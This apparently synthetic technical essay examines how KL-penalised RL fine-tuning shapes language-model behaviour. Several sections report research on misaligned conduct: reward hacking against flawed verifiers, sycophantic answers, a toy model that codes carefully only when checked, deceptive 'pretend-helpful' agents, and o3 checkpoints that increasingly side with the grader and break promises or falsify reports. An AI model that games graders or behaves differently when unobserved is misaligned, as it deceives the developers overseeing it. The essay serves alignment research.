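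Some developers don't fix the schedule in advance. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science, puzzles and instructions in eight consecutive runs, with β = 0.0001. They found that the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and slow learning. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they did a hard reset, which replaces the reference model and clears the optimiser's memory of recent gradients. Continuing the first run without a reset led to a sudden drop in scores on programming problems, while scores kept rising after the reset.

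The team also used the breaks to change the training. In the third run they added instruction-following data, and in the fourth and fifth they penalised responses that never ended. Later runs doubled the number of responses per prompt and then the length limit. A forecaster would have had to predict when the scores would stall and what the developers would do about it. A hard reset also clears the optimiser's memory, which doesn't change the optimum but can change the path training takes, so the benefit of a hard reset may not come from the reference model alone.

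Ackermann and colleagues dispute the idea that resets work by stopping the KL term from dominating. If that were the main reason, a weaker penalty from the start, or one that weakened over time, should have worked as well.

Resets can also be built into the loss. The methods behind Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models fit the log-ratio between the new and current policies to the reward minus a baseline for each prompt. A baseline of β log Z gives the exact optimum, but Kimi K2 uses the average reward, which is easier to estimate. Huang and colleagues show that this biases each round's solution towards its reference. Each round then no longer adds exactly r/β to the log-odds, although a stronger penalty makes the difference small.

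### Iterated DPO

So far, the reward has stayed the same while the reference changed. In iterated DPO, both depend on the previous round. The developer samples responses from the current model, labels them to form new preference pairs, and runs DPO with the current model as the reference. The resulting model then generates the responses for the next round.

Xiong and colleagues did this for three rounds with models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. They split 60,000 problems into three sets, one per round. For each problem, they sampled 20 solutions from the current model and 10 from the previous one, checked the final answers, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. Problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions gave no pair. As the share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, the mix of problems that could supply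 pairs changed.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems for Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from Google.

| Training | β | GSM8K, school problems | MATH, contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three rounds, SFT model as fixed reference | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds, reference updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Three rounds, reference updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
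| Three rounds, reference updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

Updating the reference improved scores a lot, but the reset equivalence doesn't explain why. If the reward gap between correct and incorrect solutions is 1, three rounds at β = 0.5 multiply the odds of a correct solution by exp(6), while training with a fixed reference at β = 0.1 multiplies them by exp(10). The model trained with the fixed reference should therefore have favoured correct solutions more, but it scored lower on both tests.

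One reason is that β is a poor measure of distance here. In these pairs, a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum, and how far the model moves depends on when training stops. Xiong and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems, typically after 150 to 600 steps.

The weak penalty of β = 0.01 gave the largest improvement in the first round, but its gains shrank in the second and third, so a forecaster who judged each setting by its first round would have picked the wrong one. The researchers think the model lost diversity too quickly and so produced less useful data. Sampling only from the current model had a similar effect, leaving MATH accuracy at 49.5% with no improvement in the third round.

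Another finding fits the reweighting explanation better. When the researchers allowed many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained model's advantage over the SFT model disappeared beyond about 16 attempts. Training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to produce solutions that the SFT model could already find.

The chaining rule can still describe iterated DPO, but each reward now has the previous model inside it:

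log π_n(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + Σ_i r_i(x, y; π_(i−1))/β_i + constant

Someone who has only π_0 can't compute this sum without also predicting the data for every round.

An error therefore affects the next round in two ways. It enters the new reference, where it shifts the log-odds as before, and it changes which responses people or programs compare. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a missed optimum, that the forecaster expects the flattering answer C in 0.5% of responses after stage 1, but the true rate is 5.1%. If the next round samples 30 responses to the prompt, C has a 15% chance of appearing at least once under the forecast and a 79% chance under the true rate. If C never appears, the new pairs contain no direct information about it, and any change in its probability depends on how the network spreads updates from other responses.

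When C does appear, the result depends on the labels. Careful graders would mark it down, so the round would correct the earlier error, which a fixed reward model with a blind spot could never do. Graders who like flattery would reward it and make the error worse. The same applies to RLHF when developers collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model. The new data can keep the reward accurate as the policy changes, but it makes the outcome harder to forecast from the starting model because the forecaster must also predict the labels.

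## Weak penalties and no penalty

Premise 4 of the chaining rule requires a positive, known β. Many developers now set β close to zero or drop the penalty. The reweighting formula still gives a definite answer when β is small, but the latest reward determines nearly all of it. If β is zero, there may be no single answer.

### How a weak penalty lets the last reward win

In the three-response example, stage 1 rewards the correct answer A, and stage 2 gives too much reward to C, the wrong answer that flatters the user. The table shows the results of rerunning stage 2 with smaller values of β. The last column gives C's probability when the developer skips stage 1.

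| β in stage 2 | A | B | C | C without stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.906 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.710 | 0.005 | 0.285 | 0.518 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

The final log-odds of C over A are −3.91 − 1 + 1/β, where the terms come from the base model, stage 1 and stage 2, in that order. C therefore overtakes A when β falls below about 0.2. The chaining rule still holds exactly, and stage 1 still divides the odds of C over A by e. But at β = 0.1, that lowers C's probability only from 99.8% to 99.4%, a change too small for users to notice.

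The search stage of Rufus-Air uses β = 0.001. At that value, stage 2 would add 1,000 to the log-odds, and A could stay as common as C only if the earlier model made C about 10^434 times rarer than A. Scoring C just 0.005 above A would be enough to reverse their order. A forecast at the optimum therefore depends on reward differences far smaller than the errors in any learned reward model.

Real stages with such a small β almost certainly stop long before this optimum. The number of training steps, which the formula doesn't include, then limits the change more than the penalty does.

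### What a small divergence permits

At β = 0.1, stage 2 turns a model that almost never flatters into one that almost always does, yet the KL divergence between them is only 5.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Giving C all the probability would increase the divergence only slightly, because the divergence when a response becomes certain is minus the log of its starting probability.

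More generally, suppose some kind of response has probability q under the reference model. The cheapest way to raise it to p is to leave all other odds unchanged, which costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table shows how common a rare behaviour can become within a given KL budget.

| KL divergence from the reference | Behaviour that starts at one in a million | Behaviour that starts at one in a billion |
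|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 27% |

A thousandfold difference in the starting probability has little effect on the result. Average KL can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If the policy moves 5 nats from the reference on one prompt in a hundred and does not change on the rest, the logged average is 0.05 nats.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a penalty guarantees when an automatic checker accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds

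(1 − initial acceptance rate)/β

For a model that passes half the time, the limit on the KL divergence is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This bound is useless above 2 nats, because it allows a change of 100 percentage points. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points for this model, a developer would need β = 25, and at that strength the optimal policy passes only 51% of the time.

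The penalty also limits the size of the change but not its direction. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical worlds that have the same checker but in which the correct responses and the hacks are swapped. Training produces an identical record in both, because neither the reward nor the penalty depends on which accepted responses are correct. An update that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other, so no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to correct the updates.

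The reweighting formula gives a more optimistic prediction for the same stage. Correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, so their relative odds shouldn't change. If the reference model gives 36% correct responses, 4% hacks and 60% rejected ones, a very weak penalty leads to 90% correct responses and 10% hacks. At the exact optimum, correctness on the training prompts can't fall.

Yet in Moya and colleagues' language model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell. They say this can happen because responses share parameters. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, and hacks contribute more to each update as they become more common. A forecaster with the right reward and β could miss both effects.

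### When reward errors have heavy tails

A learned reward model has no upper limit on its scores, which creates another way for a small divergence to do harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start from four premises:

1. The proxy reward of a response is its true value plus an error.
2. Among the reference model's responses, the error has a heavy tail: the chance of an error above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.
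3. The true value has a light tail, so extremely good responses are much rarer than extreme errors.
4. The reward depends only on the finished text.

For any reward target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy provably meets both while its true value stays at about the reference model's level. The policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives a response whose reward is enormously higher than its true value.

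Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02.

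The reweighting formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) that defines Z is then infinite at every β. A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so Z stays finite, but a few extreme responses can dominate it. A forecaster who estimates Z from a sample would almost certainly miss those responses.

The conclusion reverses if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. The true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a weak penalty is an advantage.

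The independence assumption is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues think reward models violate it in practice. In their example, the errors average out to zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have noisy scores. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for reward does not improve quality.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched directly for text that the larger reward model overrates. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about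 0.02.

This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Their errors could still be harmful, because over-optimisation happens with ordinary reward models too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because error and value are dependent. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works.

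The theorem also doesn't cover pass-or-fail rewards, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. Developers could cap other rewards too, but this can misstate the goal. If a trading agent's reward ignores profits and losses beyond some size, the agent has no reason to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist within the KL budget, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the bad outcome is less likely with a fixed β than when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target.

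### When the reference model only imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question the reference model instead of the reward. Developers penalise departure from a pretrained model because the model imitates people, and they trust people to avoid certain disasters. But the penalty measures distance from the model, so a policy can stay close to it and still behave very differently from people.

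Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The model is still a good imitation, since the divergence from the people to the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has a penalty of zero, but the divergence from that policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the action that people never take.

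The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every account of human behaviour a computer program could express. Each extra bit of program length halves an account's prior weight. When something happens that is unprecedented in the data, many accounts that gave the same predictions for past behaviour give different predictions for what people will do next. The data can't distinguish between these accounts, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior.

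One of these accounts is "behave as people do until event E happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If E and the reward are both simple to describe, the program for this account is only slightly longer than the program for ordinary human behaviour. The imitator therefore has to assign it some probability, even if no person would act that way.

A policy that follows this account after E can get close to the maximum reward. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about the extra length of the program. If that length is 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however many actions the policy takes. Each action that fits the account raises the probability the imitator assigns to the account, so the next such action adds less divergence.

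More training data barely helps. The simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument has two weak points. Real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and the idea that they share such imitators' preference for short programs is a conjecture. The argument also applies a single KL budget to one long sequence of actions, whereas most fine-tuning penalises each response separately.

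Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by fine-tuning a language model with Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, as the reference. Mixtral tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. They call the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad", and accept that it doesn't confirm the premise that reward-maximising policies are simple. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build one at scale.

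Neither this theorem nor the one on heavy tails contradicts the reweighting formula. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds of a behaviour can still change by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 50% unless β is less than about 0.07. But a forecaster has to know that the behaviour exists and what reward it will earn, and a sample from the reference model is unlikely to reveal either.

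### Setting β to zero

Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, if there is only one. Korbak and colleagues describe this as distribution collapse. In the three-response example, the predicted probability of C would be 100% regardless of the base model and stage 1.

Pass-or-fail rewards usually leave several responses tied for the highest reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gives one particular wrong answer the other 70%. With a tiny β, the formula predicts algebra and geometry in a ratio of two to one. With β at zero, any policy that never gives the wrong answer is optimal, even one that uses only geometry.

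According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DAPO and GSPO, two 2025 successors to GRPO, drop the KL penalty so that the model can learn more. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage also has no penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model and Kimi K2 kept the penalty but updated the reference model during training.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum at β = 0.001 is almost the same as at β = 0, except that the penalty still breaks ties between policies with equal reward. But even a tiny β can affect the path training takes, as it did in NVIDIA's runs.

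PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Clipping slows the policy's movement, but it doesn't limit the total distance or pull the policy back towards its starting point, as a penalty would. For each token in a batch, PPO and GRPO compare its new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, further change in that direction no longer improves the objective. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the comparison starts again from there. A token's probability can therefore grow by 20% per batch, going from one in a million to more than half in about 75 batches.

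### The nearest successful policy

The best reply to the problem of ties is that training itself selects among the tied policies. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends towards the reward-maximising policy closest to where the model started, even with no penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues begin their argument by sampling from the starting model and keeping only the responses that pass. This gives the starting model conditioned on success, and they prove that no other fully successful policy has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. In the example, the conditioned model uses algebra two-thirds of the time and geometry one-third, and its divergence is 1.20 nats. The divergence is 1.61 nats for a policy that uses only algebra and 2.30 for one that uses only geometry.

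The paper next treats reinforcement learning as repeated filtering. Each round conditions the current policy on success, then fits the network to the result. If the network can represent a suitable family of distributions and each fit is exact, the process converges to the nearest successful policy the network can represent.

This would largely repair premise 4 for pass-or-fail rewards. An unpenalised stage would have a definite prediction, which is the formula's limit as β approaches zero. Several such stages on the same prompts, in any order, would produce the base model conditioned on passing every check, provided that some responses pass them all.

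The exact fit matters, though. The simple policy from the account of coverage collapse stores one adjustable score per response and is trained with small steps along the exact gradient. Algebra and geometry both receive a reward of 1, but algebra starts out twice as common, so its score rises twice as fast at first. When the policy reaches a 99% success rate, it uses algebra about 14 times as often as geometry, and the ratio is still growing. Its divergence from the starting model is then 1.34 nats, although 1.14 would have been enough for the same success rate.

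This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows inexact fits only if the errors have a finite sum, and here they don't. But it means small gradient steps need not lead to the nearest successful policy, even without the complications of a neural network. Shenfeld and colleagues add that real networks don't generally form the kind of family the theorem requires. They offer the theorem to explain a tendency, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as an exact rule.

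### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others by SFT, trying many settings for each method. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated tests, most sharply after maths training.

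To find out why, they built a much smaller problem with several equally good solutions. A network is given a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer, so "4" is acceptable for a picture of an 8. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes together, then trained it further on digits alone while measuring how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

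Across hundreds of runs, KL(π_0‖π), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting better than any other quantity. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for reinforcement learning and SFT alike. The usual direction, KL(π‖π_0), explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL(π_0‖π) explained 71%.

The most convincing test used SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

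Later results on language models are weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), and found similar forgetting in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also updated the model immediately after each set of samples, so clipping had no effect. Neither the penalty nor clipping therefore explains the limited forgetting in most of these runs. They attribute it to training on the model's own current responses.

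But they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π_0‖π) and forgetting. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 1B. Each cell shows the KL divergence, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Training method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
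| SFT on its own correct answers | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO moved least and forgot least, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. But the pattern doesn't hold across tasks. GRPO on puzzles moved further than SFT on instructions but forgot nothing, while the SFT model lost 26 points. A forecaster therefore can't use the curve relating divergence to forgetting on one task to predict forgetting on another.

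The middle row is a problem for any prediction based on the target alone. Its training data are the starting model's own responses with the wrong ones removed, so they are samples from the starting model conditioned on success. SFT on those samples should lead to the nearest successful policy. Instead, the model moved much further than under GRPO and usually forgot much more. With only five samples per prompt, the model may have fitted the samples themselves rather than the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

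Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked for the same relationship in models that learned new facts from documents. They measured eight correlations across two models, two sets of documents and two older skills. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, and three were negative, all for biomedical documents. Each is based on only six models, so none differs reliably from zero. All the training was supervised, so the result is a weak challenge to the law and doesn't test the claim about reinforcement learning.

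They also added a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to supervised training, with mixed results. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on synthetic news stories, its score on hard maths problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from training on several tasks in a row, which is closer to a real pipeline. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task right after training on it and again at the end of the sequence.

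| Training method | Average accuracy right after each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GSPO, no KL penalty | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a lot. After unpenalised GRPO, accuracy on navigation ended at 15%, below the 21% the model scored before any of this training. The penalty cut GRPO's average loss from 10.9 points to 6.5. In models of other sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning on new tasks but did not consistently improve final scores.

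Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the prompts on which developers measure the penalty. The penalty compares the two models on the current task's prompts, so it may not limit how much their answers differ on earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues prove that a KL divergence measured on an earlier task's prompts does limit the loss of reward on that task. But computing it requires the old prompts, which may no longer be available at a later stage.

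## Prompts the stage never trained on

A stage's objective averages reward and penalty over the stage's own prompts. A prompt outside the data doesn't affect that average, so the policy can be optimal whatever it does on that prompt. Premise 5 of the chaining rule therefore limits forecasts to training prompts. Losing this premise harms predictions of how a model generalises more than losing any of the other four, because users rarely send a prompt that appeared in training, and questions about a model's goals mostly concern situations that training didn't include.

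Training a network on some prompts also changes its answers to prompts it never trained on, because all prompts share the same weights. The size and direction of those changes depend on the network and the optimiser, neither of which appears in the reweighting formula. If the policy instead stored a separate distribution for every prompt, training would leave the distributions for unused prompts the same as the reference model's.

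### Three solutions to one training prompt

Suppose two prompts both ask for a program. Prompt x_1 says that someone will check the work, and x_2 says that nobody will. The model can write a careful program or a careless one, and the log-odds of the careful program are

w·f(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x)

The feature f_1 is 1 for any programming task, while f_2 is 1 if someone will check the work and −1 if nobody will, so f(x_1) = (1, 1) and f(x_2) = (1, −1). Both weights are zero in the reference model, so the two programs are equally likely.

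The stage trains only on x_1, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the careful program and 0 for the careless one. The reweighting formula then requires log-odds of 2 for the careful program on x_1, or a probability of 0.881. Any two weights that sum to 2 produce these log-odds.

| Weights | Careful program on x_1 | Careful program on x_2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 | Usually careful, checked or not |
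| (0, 2) | 0.881 | 0.119 | Careful when checked, careless when not |
| (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.5 | Careful when checked, undecided when not |

On x_1, all three solutions have the same average reward and the same KL divergence from the reference model, 0.33 nats, so the optimiser determines which one training reaches. Each step of gradient ascent changes the weights in proportion to f(x_1), which is (1, 1), so weights that start at zero stay equal and end at (1, 1). Their effects cancel on x_2, so the model stays at 0.5 there.

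A different optimiser would lead to a different result. If the second weight's learning rate were three times the first's, training would end at (0.5, 1.5), and the probability of a careful program on x_2 would fall to 0.27. Adam, a very common optimiser, rescales each weight's steps separately. The result also depends on the starting point: a reference model with weights (1, −1) also gives 0.5 on x_1, but plain gradient ascent would take it to (2, 0).

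With plain gradient ascent on a single prompt x, the log-odds on any other prompt x′ change by

(change on x) × [f(x)·f(x′)] / [f(x)·f(x)]

A programming task that doesn't mention checking, with features (1, 0), would get half the change and end at 0.73.

If the features never changed, the spillover from each stage would add a fixed amount to the log-odds on each prompt, whatever model the stage started from, and a forecaster could sum those amounts. In a real network, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the weights takes the place of f(x), and it changes as the network learns. The overlap between a maths prompt and a medical one in the fifth stage therefore depends on the four stages before it.

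Developers can narrow the range of solutions by also applying the KL penalty to prompts like x_2, without any reward. The optimum then keeps x_2 at exactly 0.5. But developers have to think of those prompts in advance, and the penalty preserves whatever the reference model did on them, good or bad.

### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

The same ambiguity applies to goals. If a developer rewards a predictive model for helpful answers, Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model might come to predict what a very helpful AI would write or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, since both fit the reward. In another of their examples, people rate the beauty of images from a simulated camera, and their ratings are the reward. The model could learn to predict a more beautiful world, the rater's tastes, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

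Suppose, under the Bayesian reading of the reweighting formula, that the pretrained model treats a helpful author as three times as probable as a pretender, and that both would give the rewarded answers equally often on the training prompts. Rewarding those answers is then evidence for neither, and the odds stay at three to one however long training lasts. Even this result assumes that the network carries what it infers about the author from one prompt to the next. The formula itself updates each prompt's responses separately and has no variable for the author.

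Hubinger and colleagues conclude that knowing a model's training task is not enough to use it safely, because its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. A forecaster also needs a hypothesis about what the model has learned to compute. For a pretrained language model, their candidates include a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks a person to imitate, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They argue for the predictor view partly on the grounds that prediction is a simple objective and therefore one a network is more likely to learn.

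### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this ambiguity in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. An intent-aligned model does what its developers intend. The two kinds of model can act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

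To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which some claim is true. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks, and the measure was

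gap = log-odds of comprehensions in copy 1 − log-odds of comprehensions in copy 2

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The researchers chose this elaborate design because a model told the grader's preference in the prompt might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. Also, when they described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

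They validated the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, which may explain the exception.

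The main study used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that built the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairings of authorities and two directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairings changed comparatively little.

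Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
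| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The difference between the two columns is more informative than either figure alone. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before this fine-tuning, probably because they made honesty and promises more salient. The trend in coding style was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but weaker and less certain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found that neither explained the rise. The small change in the pairings without the grader supports their finding about absorption, since better absorption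 would probably have widened those gaps too.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests gave further support. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the forum user vigji, describes a course project that repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. One small replication on a different model is weak evidence about o3, but it counts against the idea that RLVR always makes a model reward-seeking.

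### Why the formula could not have predicted the shift

On a training prompt where the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an intent-aligned model can both perfectly match the response distribution the formula gives. They then have the same log-ratios, average reward and KL divergence. Even a forecaster who knew the reward for every response, the exact β and the whole reference model could not have predicted which model training would produce.

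The formula predicts more cheating on prompts where the grader rewards cheating, but it doesn't predict whether a model that cheats there will also break promises in a different task after learning something new about graders.

The test also fine-tunes the model before measuring it, which makes the gap harder to predict. Two networks could give the same distribution of responses to every prompt and still change differently when fine-tuned on the same documents, because the change depends on their weights. So even knowing the o3 checkpoints' exact distribution of responses to every prompt might not have been enough to predict the gap. A forecaster would need to know how each network stores what it has learned about graders, users and developers.

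Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more varied prompts, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong goal, would work on a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards earns a high reward on the new prompts too, so training doesn't penalise it. Every training prompt also has a grader, so training can't directly cover the case that matters most, where the model believes that no grader is present or that the grader no longer has power over it.

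### Defining the reward on every prompt

A defender of the formula could reply that a learned reward model scores any response to any prompt, so the formula defines an optimum for every prompt, including those outside the training set. On this view, premise 5 only concerns how widely the forecaster applies the reward.

The reply doesn't account for the two-prompt example. Suppose the reward model also gives the careful program 1 and the careless one 0 on x_2. The extended formula then predicts a probability of 0.881 for the careful program on x_2. If the scores are reversed, it predicts 0.119. Gradient ascent on x_1 ends with that probability at 0.5 in both cases, because the stage never computed the reward on x_2.

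The reply helps only if the forecaster knows the reward on the new prompts and knows that the network's implicit reward generalises to them in the same way as the stated reward. Getting the reward is easy with a learned reward model, though its scores may be poor far from its training data. A coding stage that runs tests may have no natural reward for a medical question. Knowing how the implicit reward generalises requires a theory of how the network and optimiser carry changes between prompts, and the formula was supposed to replace such a theory.

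The forecaster also can't solve this by choosing an extension of the reward to new prompts that seems natural. "Reward whatever is helpful" and "reward whatever looks helpful to the grader" may agree on every training prompt, so picking one means guessing the model's goal. After training, some reward defined on all prompts will fit the model exactly, but only because every change to a model is a reweighting of its outputs.

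The reply works better when a stage's prompts are a broad sample of what users will ask. Most new prompts then have close neighbours in the training data, and a network that changes smoothly between similar prompts should do roughly what the formula predicts. The formula would then be useful for forecasting ordinary behaviour, such as the tone of everyday chat, and least useful for rare or new situations.

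### A posterior over weights

Other researchers build theories of the weights themselves. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The original theory describes Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks, in which many different weights produce the same behaviour.

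They start from a prior φ(w) over weights and update it on n episodes of experience, D_n:

p(w|D_n) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

G_n(w) estimates the regret, which is how far the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. The episodes can come from earlier versions of the policy, so each episode's regret is multiplied by the episode's probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

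This resembles the reweighting formula, which multiplies a starting distribution by the exponential of a reward, but it is a distribution over weights instead of responses. A full set of weights determines the answer to every prompt, so the posterior makes predictions about situations outside the training data.

When n is large, the share of the posterior near a given solution is roughly proportional to exp(−F), where

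F = n G_n + λ log n

The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low when a large volume of nearby weights performs almost as well. This is the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start from. A complex policy with lower regret takes over from a simpler one when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

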